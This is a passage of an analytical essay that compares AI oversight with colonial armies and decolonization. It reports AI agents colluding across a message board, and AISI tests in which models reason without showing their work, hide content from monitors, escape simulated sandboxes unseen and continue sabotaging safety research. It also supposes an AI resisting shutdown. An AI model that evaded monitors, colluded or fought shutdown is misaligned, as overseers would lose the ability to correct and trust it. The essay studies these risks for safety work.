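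The main cause in the sepsis task was diffusion of responsibility, meaning each agent left the safety of the whole program to someone else. Teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often and did less about the harm they noticed. These differences accounted for 84 percent of the gap. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements first worked much better.

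None of those agents had a reason to deceive anyone. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is more worrying because supposedly isolated agents cooperated in breaking the rules. In a summary of METR's investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that more than 50 agents had posted on their message board within a few hours of the first message, and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the others. Almost all of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model.

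The incident means that developers can't assume copies of a model will act independently just because they run in separate places. An overseer that is a copy of the system it checks therefore needs particularly careful testing. But the incident does not show that an AI overseer would side with the system it was checking, because the agents were not supposed to be overseeing one another, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

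### Monitoring in late 2026

Developers typically monitor an advanced AI agent by having another review its actions and the reasoning it writes down before acting, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The institute (AISI) is a British government research body that tests new models before release.

In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 interviews with experts to describe how such oversight might break down. The institute's later tests, published on December 2 in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were already weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

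Written reasoning is useful to a monitor only if a model needs to write it. The Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model had solved only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

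The institute also told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos, tested in a pre-release version with safeguards turned off, refused in 64 percent of all runs, so these successes came to about 16 percent of the total if it made an attempt whenever it didn't refuse. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

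OpenAI expects the trend to continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) finds that models with better basic training can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what it does write. These abilities are only indirect measures of how well a monitor would do, but both suggest that monitoring will get harder as models improve.

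AISI still considers monitoring useful, and the tests measured what models could do when instructed, not how often they try it in ordinary work. But for the chain of overseers, the trend in this ability matters more than its current level. If a more capable model reveals less to its overseer, oversight across the same capability gap becomes harder as both models improve.

### What weaker overseers have in their favor

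Supporters reply that an overseer can be less capable than the system it watches because its job is narrower. An auditor can find a false entry without being able to run the company, and a reader can often check a proof they could not have discovered. An overseer that looks only for stolen passwords or deleted records might work well against a system that outperforms it at everything else. This argument is convincing for dangers that people can describe in advance. It is weaker for a bad strategy or a subtly biased plan, because the overseer has to understand the work to see what is wrong with it.

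Weaker models are also cheaper to run, so a developer can have one review everything a stronger model does, or run many with different instructions. Adding overseers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes and know who is responsible for acting. Srinivasan and colleagues' remedy, naming one agent to be in charge, is easy to apply, but they tested it only on Claude models.

The best reply is that people can test an overseer on cases where they already know the answer. They can plant misbehavior in some of the work and count how often the overseer finds it. If it catches all of 300 planted cases, its true miss rate for cases of that kind is probably below 1 percent. AISI did something similar with a monitor that looks for cheating. It compared the monitor's findings with examples people identified by hand to estimate how many the monitor missed. AISI treats the monitor's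 counts as a minimum because the monitor may still miss some cases.

Testing an overseer on known cases shows how well it finds the kinds of misbehavior that people have thought of or noticed, but a more capable system might misbehave in other ways. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Even so, repeated tests with known answers give developers a number they can track. Most employers had no such number when they hired experts whose work they could not do themselves.

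### Foreign experts in Asian armies

Unlike pupils in colonial schools, who learned the skills themselves, many Asian rulers hired foreign experts and had to judge both the experts' work and their loyalty without having those skills.

Gunfounders were relatively easy to judge, because a ruler could fire the gun, but they were harder to keep. The Hungarian founder Orban first offered to work for the Byzantine emperor, who could not afford him. He then went to the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II, whose army used Orban's giant cannon against the emperor's capital, Constantinople, in 1453. In the early sixteenth century, two Milanese founders deserted the Portuguese to make guns for the ruler of Calicut in southern India. They died a few years later while planning to return to the Portuguese.

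Officers had far more power over their employers. In the 1780s the Maratha ruler Mahadji Sindhia hired Benoît de Boigne, a soldier from Savoy, to raise infantry battalions that drilled and fought in the European way. The battalions helped Sindhia dominate much of northern India. By 1803 his successor, Daulat Rao Sindhia, had tens of thousands of these troops, most of them under the French commander Pierre Cuillier-Perron and other officers of European descent.

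When war with Britain broke out that August, Governor-General Richard Wellesley offered money to officers who would leave Sindhia's service, and many of the British ones accepted. Perron, who had already lost Sindhia's confidence, gave himself up to the British in early September and kept his fortune. A British officer who had just left Sindhia's army guided the troops who stormed its great fortress at Aligarh. Another French commander, Louis Bourquin, surrendered soon after losing a battle outside Delhi.

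Some European officers stayed, including Anthony Pohlmann, a Hanoverian who commanded Sindhia's infantry at Assaye on September 23. The infantry killed or wounded nearly 1,600 men before it lost. At Laswari on November 1, with almost all the Europeans gone, the battalions still fought so well that the British commander Gerard Lake thought French officers might have changed the result. The soldiers had kept their skills, but Sindhia had not trained enough commanders to replace the ones who left. In the peace treaty that December, he had to promise not to employ subjects of countries at war with Britain.

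Ranjit Singh, who ruled the Sikh empire in the Punjab until 1839, prepared better. From 1822 he hired veterans of Napoleon's armies, including Jean-François Allard and Jean-Baptiste Ventura. He reportedly made such officers promise to fight any enemy, even their own countries, and encouraged them to marry locally. He also had his own subjects learn to command the new regiments and cast guns.

After his death, rivals for the throne murdered one another and soldiers' committees took over much of the army. Soldiers killed some of the foreign officers and frightened others away, and most of the leading ones had left by the end of 1843. When war with Britain began two years later, the Sikh army fought almost entirely under its own officers. It came close to winning at Ferozeshah in December 1845, where about 2,400 on the British side were killed or wounded, but it lost the war early the next year.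 Many historians accuse its two main commanders, Lal Singh and Tej Singh, of secretly helping the British. Neither was European, so replacing the foreigners did not ensure loyalty.

The Sikh army coped better than Sindhia's after losing its foreign officers because it had people who could replace them. A government that used AI overseers could likewise keep staff who can do the checking themselves and use models from more than one supplier. Both would be expensive, and neither would help much once the staff or the other models could no longer follow the work.

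### Loyalty by training

*Precedents for the Unprecedented* collects cases in which hired soldiers turned on their employers. In two of them, the employer betrayed the soldiers first. Carthage delayed and cut the pay of mercenaries who had fought for it against Rome, and they rebelled and nearly took the city. The Byzantine court arranged the murder of the leader of the Catalan Company, a band it had hired to fight the Turks. The company then devastated Thrace and seized the Duchy of Athens.

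Other rulers tried to produce loyalty through training, which is closer to what AI developers do. The sultans of Egypt bought boys from the steppe, cut them off from their families and trained them as cavalry, known as Mamluks. When the sultan al-Salih Ayyub died during a war, Mamluk officers controlled the main army, the forts and the treasury, and they soon took the throne.

The Ottoman sultans took boys from Christian families in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and raised them in barracks as Janissaries, who were legally the sultan's slaves. The Janissaries were disciplined and dependable infantry for generations. Over time, they acquired wealth and connections in Istanbul, mutinied over pay, killed Sultan Osman II and blocked military reform. Sultan Mahmud II destroyed the corps in 1826.

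A collection of disasters leaves out the many hired soldiers who served faithfully, so it can't show how often such soldiers betray their employers. The Janissaries are still the most useful case for AI. Their training worked under the conditions it was designed for and stopped working after they gained money and power of their own. Similarly, an AI overseer that behaves well in a test might not behave well in a position where it would be hard to replace.

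### How a model differs from an officer

A developer can make a thousand copies of a model and offer each one a bribe to see what it would do, which Sindhia could not do with Perron. AISI has tested whether models would continue work that had already begun to sabotage AI safety research. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 3 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and zero for Claude Opus 4.7. A developer can then change the training and test the next version, whereas a ruler could only dismiss an officer and hope for a better one.

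These tests are less informative if the model recognizes them, just as Perron would have refused a bribe if he had suspected that Sindhia was behind it to test him. AISI found that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment test. This doesn't mean that the model behaved differently as a result, but it makes good results harder to interpret.

Wellesley's offer to Sindhia's officers worked because they could take the money, keep their savings and retire to Europe. A model has no home country or pension, and it can't leave its owner's computers unless it breaks out of them, so it lacks the motive that led those officers to leave. But a misaligned overseer could still fail its employer because it shares aims with the system it is supposed to check, and the two might even be copies of the same model.

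### A trial of the whole chain

Nobody has yet published a realistic test of a long chain of overseers. A developer could run one with models it already has. The chain would start with a model small enough for people to study thoroughly and continue through five or six increasingly capable ones, with each approved model helping to judge the next. A separate team would secretly train some of the models to pursue a harmful aim, then count how often the chain wrongly approved one of them.

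The developer could then compare the result with pⁿ, the success rate predicted from the single steps. If the whole chain did much worse, that would mean errors at one level make errors at the next more likely. Repeating the test with overseers from a different company would show how much shared blind spots matter.

A simpler measurement, repeated every year, would also help. AISI could have the best model that people had good reason to trust a year earlier monitor the newest one, and publish the share of planted misbehavior it caught. If that share held steady for several years while both models improved, people could reasonably expect AI-assisted oversight to keep up for a while longer. If it fell steadily, they should use whatever time such oversight still gave them to slow frontier AI development or find another method.

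## Whether catching up is what ended colonial rule

France exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960, and Algeria became independent in July 1962. The Algerian rebels had fought France for almost eight years, but they had no aircraft and few heavy weapons, so they never came close to matching the French army.

Most colonies were still much weaker than their rulers when they became independent. Britain was far richer and better armed than India in 1947 or Ghana in 1957, and Belgium had the same advantage over the Congo in 1960. Yet all three views of AI rest on the assumption that a weaker side must close the capability gap to regain control, and differ only on whether people can do it. If colonies won self-rule without closing the gap, people might not have to match advanced AI either, provided they have whatever the colonies had instead.

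### Five explanations

The explanation of decolonization closest to catch-up is that colonized peoples acquired the organization and schooling to run a modern state, then used them to demand a state of their own. The Indian National Congress fits this explanation well, but the Congo does not, because it had fewer than 30 university graduates at independence.

Armed struggle could make a colony cost more than it was worth, even if the rebels lost. Britain had largely defeated the Mau Mau rebels in Kenya by the end of 1956, but Kenya still became independent in 1963. Many other colonies, including Ghana, won independence without a war, though wars elsewhere may have persuaded colonial powers not to risk one.

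The Second World War also weakened the European empires. Britain ended the war owing India about £1.3 billion, and in 1946 it had to borrow $3.75 billion from the United States. But wartime weakness can't explain every case. Portugal stayed neutral and kept its African colonies for three more decades, until 1974, when army officers who were tired of fighting rebels in three of them overthrew the government.

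Outside pressure and public opinion in the colonizing countries mattered too. American threats to withhold aid helped push the Netherlands out of Indonesia in 1949. But the United States was inconsistent, and by 1954 it was paying for most of France's war in Indochina.

Finally, rulers needed the people they ruled. *Military Loyalty in the Colonial Context* (Roy 2009) describes British rule in India as heavily dependent on an army of Indian soldiers under British officers. Indians also collected taxes, ran trains and kept records. Mohandas Gandhi argued as early as 1909 that the British held India only because Indians cooperated, which meant Indians could end British rule by no longer cooperating.

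These explanations often work together. For example, a party needs organization to call a strike, and a strike does more damage to a government that is short of money. The mixture varied widely among India, Indochina and Algeria.

### India and the loyalty of its army

In 1947 fewer than 500 British members of the Indian Civil Service helped govern about 400 million people, so British rule depended on Indian cooperation. The Indian National Congress tried to exploit this dependence in three national campaigns. From 1920 to 1922 its supporters boycotted courts, schools and British cloth. In 1930 Gandhi walked to the sea to make salt in defiance of a government monopoly, and the government jailed about 60,000 people in the campaign that followed. In August 1942, with Japanese troops near the border, Congress demanded that Britain leave at once, and crowds cut railway and telegraph lines.

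The government answered the 1942 revolt by jailing the Congress leaders and sending in more than 50 battalions. It regained control of most areas within about two months. Non-cooperation made India harder to govern, but Britain could still hold the country as long as Indian soldiers and police obeyed orders.

By the winter of 1945–46 British leaders were less sure that Indian forces would stay loyal. The government had put three officers on trial for joining the Indian National Army, which had fought on Japan's side, and much of the Indian public treated them as heroes. On February 18, 1946, sailors in Bombay mutinied over bad food, poor conditions and a commander's racist abuse. The mutiny spread to more than 10,000 sailors on a total of 56 ships and shore bases. It ended within days, after the British assembled a stronger force and Indian political leaders urged the sailors to surrender.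 That spring John Thorne, a senior official in Delhi, advised that the government could no longer take the loyalty of its Indian services for granted.

In December 1945 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, wrote in a letter that Britain could deal with an armed rising if the Indian Army did its duty, but that otherwise "the picture would be very different" (cited in Marston, *The Indian Army and the End of the Raj*). In a message to his military chiefs, he doubted that Britain could keep Indian troops loyal and said it lacked the forces to hold India against a widespread guerrilla movement.

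The army never collapsed. Marston stresses that it stayed largely disciplined even in 1947, when the partition of India and Pakistan set off massacres among the communities its soldiers came from. The naval mutiny did not cause Britain to open talks either, because the cabinet had already decided in January 1946 to send ministers to India to negotiate. But British leaders could no longer count on the army in a large revolt, and they had neither the money nor the British troops to replace it. Independence depended on the Indians who carried British weapons disobeying, or on the British fearing that they might, rather than on Indians getting better weapons than the British army had.

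### Indochina and Algeria

Catching up in weapons mattered more in Indochina. The Viet Minh, a communist-led independence movement, had been at war with France since 1946. In late 1953 French troops fortified the remote valley of Dien Bien Phu, hoping to draw the Viet Minh into a battle that French firepower would win.

China had given the Viet Minh up to 48 American 105-millimeter howitzers, which Chinese communist forces had captured in the Chinese civil war and in Korea. Viet Minh soldiers and porters dragged the two-ton guns through the jungle with ropes and pulleys, which took about seven nights per gun, and dug them into the hills above the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. On March 13, 1954, about 50,000 Viet Minh troops attacked roughly 11,000 defenders. Viet Minh guns soon closed the airstrip, so France could supply the garrison only by parachute. The garrison fell on May 7, and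 the Viet Minh took more than 10,000 prisoners.

The Viet Minh had caught up in artillery in one valley, Dien Bien Phu, using guns they could not make. They still had no air force, and France had lost only a small part of its forces in Indochina. France could have kept fighting, but support for the war at home had already declined. A new prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, took office in June 1954 promising peace within a month, and the Geneva agreement of July 21 left the Viet Minh in control of northern Vietnam.

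The Algerian rebels never won a battle like that. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt on November 1, 1954, and France eventually sent more than 400,000 troops. In 1957 they broke the FLN's network in the capital, using torture widely. They also built electrified fences along the borders to keep out fighters and weapons. By 1960 perhaps 15,000 fighters or fewer remained inside Algeria, mostly in small bands.

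At that point roughly 200,000 Algerian Muslims were serving on the French side, which fits poorly with the theory that colonial rule ended when local people stopped cooperating. But France was losing the political argument. In December 1960 large crowds in Algerian cities demonstrated for independence. In a referendum the next month, about 75 percent of those who voted in France and Algeria supported self-determination for Algeria. A ceasefire followed in March 1962. Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, cite the FLN as an example of rebels who were ineffective in battle but won by influencing politics in their opponent's own country.

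### How weaker sides win wars

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied wars since 1800 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. He measured strength by multiplying each side's population by its number of soldiers, then halved the stronger side's result to allow for its other commitments. In 1965, for example, the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million soldiers, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 soldiers, a ratio of about 50 to 1 after the halving.

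The weaker side won nearly 30 percent of these wars, and its chances improved over time. The stronger side won 88.2 percent of the wars in 1800–1849 but 48.8 percent in 1950–1999, according to the French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars* (2013), a summary of Arreguín-Toft's book. These figures somewhat overstate the success of weaker sides, since his earlier study (2001) counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side.

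Arreguín-Toft explains the results by the strategies each side used. A direct strategy aims to destroy or stop the enemy's army, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare, aims to break the enemy's will to fight. The stronger side won 76 percent of the time when both sides used the same kind of strategy, but the weaker side won 63 percent of the time when one was direct and the other indirect. Wars with different strategies also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7, which gave the stronger side's public and leaders more time to lose patience.

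However, strategy explains only a small part of the trend. Wars in which the two sides used opposite strategies rose from 5.9 percent of the total in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22.2 percent after 1950. At the average success rates above, that change would have lowered the stronger side's share of victories by about six percentage points, but the share actually fell by about 39 points.

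Lyall and Wilson offer a different explanation, based on 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. Great powers defeated the rebels in 81 percent of cases before the First World War but only 40 percent afterward. Earlier armies bought or seized their food locally, and so learned who supported whom. Mechanized armies bring fuel and spare parts from far away, live on isolated bases and have fewer foot soldiers, so they struggle to tell rebels from bystanders. When they punish the wrong people, more people join the rebels.

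After 1917, the most mechanized armies were an estimated 50 percent less likely to defeat rebels than the least mechanized, though the plausible range for that reduction ran from 7 to 89 percent. Rebels also did better with foreign support and against foreign occupiers. Rough terrain, which many military writers consider a great help to guerrillas, made no clear difference.

Vehicles and aircraft made armies more powerful but gave them little information about the people they were trying to control. People facing AI may not be protected by the same lack of information, because AI can read messages in many languages and recognize faces in a crowd. A misaligned AI, or a government that used AI against its own people, could therefore have both a modern army's firepower and the local knowledge that older armies had.

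Guerrilla warfare also depends on an enemy that holds back. It leaves families and farms within the enemy's reach, and Arreguín-Toft argues that the losses can be too great if the enemy shows no restraint or wants to destroy the population. In 1900 the commanders of the Boers, Dutch-speaking settlers at war with Britain in southern Africa, were closely divided over whether to surrender. They fought on partly because they trusted the British to behave decently. The British then put Boer families in camps where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boers surrendered in 1902.

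The stronger side must also be able to survive losing. Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that big nations lose small wars because their survival is not at stake, while the weaker side's is. Arreguín-Toft doubts that this explains why weaker sides now win more often, but he agrees that frustration at home can end a long war. France, for example, could leave Algeria without endangering its own survival. An AI system that expected people to shut it down if they regained control might have as much at stake as they did, and it would have no tired voters pressing it to stop fighting.

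### How far ahead the early empires were

The capability gap may have been small when many of the empires began. J. C. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that early European expeditions overseas lacked the tactics and large armies that changed warfare within Europe. He attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to finding local allies and, above all, deferring to powerful local rulers. Hoffman gives much more weight to Europe's steadily improving guns.

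Sharman probably understates Europe's advantages by the late eighteenth century. In the 1790s, the support of the Royal Navy and more revenue than any Indian state had helped the British East India Company conquer Mysore in southern India. By the battle of Omdurman in 1898, the gap in firepower was enormous. But his argument still matters for how empires ended. If Europeans gained power largely through local allies, they could lose it when those allies left, even if nobody's weapons had changed.

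### Being needed

People could likewise have leverage over an AI system far more capable than themselves, as long as it depended on them for something. A worker who can shut down a power station does not have to understand the model that runs on its electricity to have leverage over it. But if colonized peoples had leverage mainly because their rulers depended on them, people will lose that kind of leverage as AI does more of the work.

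Europeans relied on local workers in India and most of Africa, but in the settler colonies of Australia and much of North America, settlers and the laborers they brought in did most of the work, and the original inhabitants lost nearly all their land. Disease complicates the comparison, because it weakened resistance in Australia and North America and emptied land that settlers then took. Still, the contrast suggests that a people is in greater danger when its rulers do not need it than when it is only militarily weaker.

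*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to whole societies. It argues that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can run without human work. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI can do these jobs better or more cheaply, companies and governments will adopt it for fear of falling behind their rivals. People could then lose their influence permanently, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

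Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as a precedent. These states live on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens, so they depend less on their people and can buy the loyalty of important groups. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in much the same position. It could share the money through a basic income, which would protect living standards but make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

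The evidence on oil is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one. In a 2011 study that followed countries over long periods, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no general tendency for oil to make them less democratic. But oil states still need people to staff their police and armies, so we can't infer from them what would happen in a state that needed almost nobody.

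*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That is a weakness, because people who lost their jobs could still vote and might use their votes to slow AI down. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of their growing wealth on influencing politics and public opinion. Which side would win probably depends on how quickly the jobs disappeared, which Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate.

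Another objection is that people with aligned AI could ask it to protect their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* replies that every system could do what its user asked while competition still pushed society in a direction nobody had chosen. An AI adviser might warn a company's owner that replacing the staff would weaken workers everywhere, but the owner would still have to compete with companies that had replaced theirs. Aligned AI could help people agree on common rules, but they would have to agree while they could still enforce them.

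### What AI still needs from people

In late 2026, AI still depends heavily on people. Claude Fable 5.2 falls short of a professional on most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, which covers only work done on a computer. People also do most of the physical work of building data centers, repairing power lines and running chip factories.

The supply of chips is also easy to interrupt. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. The data centers that house the chips need constant electricity. Government orders and shortages of computing power have already limited access to some leading models.

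People have one advantage that colonized peoples lacked, because they own the computers that AI runs on and can legally switch them off. But the companies that own these computers make money by keeping them on, and a country that shut down its data centers while others didn't would lose business to them. Indians faced a similar coordination problem under British rule, and the Indian National Congress spent decades building an organization that could bring millions of people out to protest at once.

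The number of people AI depends on also matters. Britain relied on millions of Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, so ordinary Indians had some leverage. AI might depend on a much smaller group of chip engineers, technicians and power workers, whose employers could pay them well enough to keep working. Everyone else could then lose their leverage long before AI could run entirely without people.

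The Indian National Congress could take 62 years to win independence because Britain needed Indians the whole time. People who rely on AI's need for human work would have to use that leverage early to secure something more durable, such as enforceable limits on AI or public control of chips, while they can still resist.

### The peoples missing from the record

Nearly all the larger colonies are now independent, but counting today's countries overstates how often conquered peoples recovered, because it leaves out those that empires destroyed or absorbed. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose empires had conquered 100 peoples and destroyed or absorbed 40 of them, and 54 of the other 60 later regained self-rule. The recovery rate would be 90 percent among the survivors but only 54 percent overall.

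Independence did not always return power to the people who had been conquered. German troops killed most of the Herero, in what is now Namibia, between 1904 and 1908. Namibia became independent in 1990, but the Herero are a small minority there. In the Americas, independence generally meant political rights for local whites. The Asian Review of Books' review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* says that "India is Indian in a way that Peru is not Incan."

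Statistics on wars have the same problem. Lyall and Wilson found 105 insurgencies before 1900 but say this is surely an undercount, especially if states wiped out some rebel groups along with their societies. Adding the missing cases would make rebels look even less successful in the nineteenth century and make their later improvement look larger.

Survivorship bias is especially serious when comparing colonial rule with AI takeover. Some conquered peoples recovered while others disappeared, but a global takeover could happen to everyone at once. A high rate of recovery among survivors would then be weak evidence about humanity's chances of recovering.

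### Counting peoples instead of wars

Historians could test the rival explanations with a dataset covering each people an empire conquered since about 1500, including those that no longer exist. For each people, they would estimate the gap in weapons, the spread of schooling, and how far the rulers relied on local soldiers, taxes and labor, then check which of these best predicted survival and self-rule. If better-armed peoples recovered no more often than worse-armed peoples whose rulers relied on them just as much, catching up in weapons would matter less than all three views assume.

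The most useful cases would be ones where the rulers' need for local workers changed for some outside reason. A new mine might require thousands of them, or a new steamship route might bring settlers to replace them. If local people gained rights when the mine opened and lost them when the settlers arrived, while the gap in weapons stayed the same, that would be good evidence that being needed protected them.

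For AI, governments could track how much of their revenue comes from taxes on wages. Kulveit and colleagues also propose measuring AI's share of the economy and the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. A more direct test would be a drill in which a data center's operator sends its staff home and records how long the machines keep running. Power companies and chipmakers could estimate the same for their own plants. If everything would stop within days or weeks, workers still have the kind of leverage that worried Attlee. If AI could keep itself running for years, refusing to work would no longer be much of a threat.
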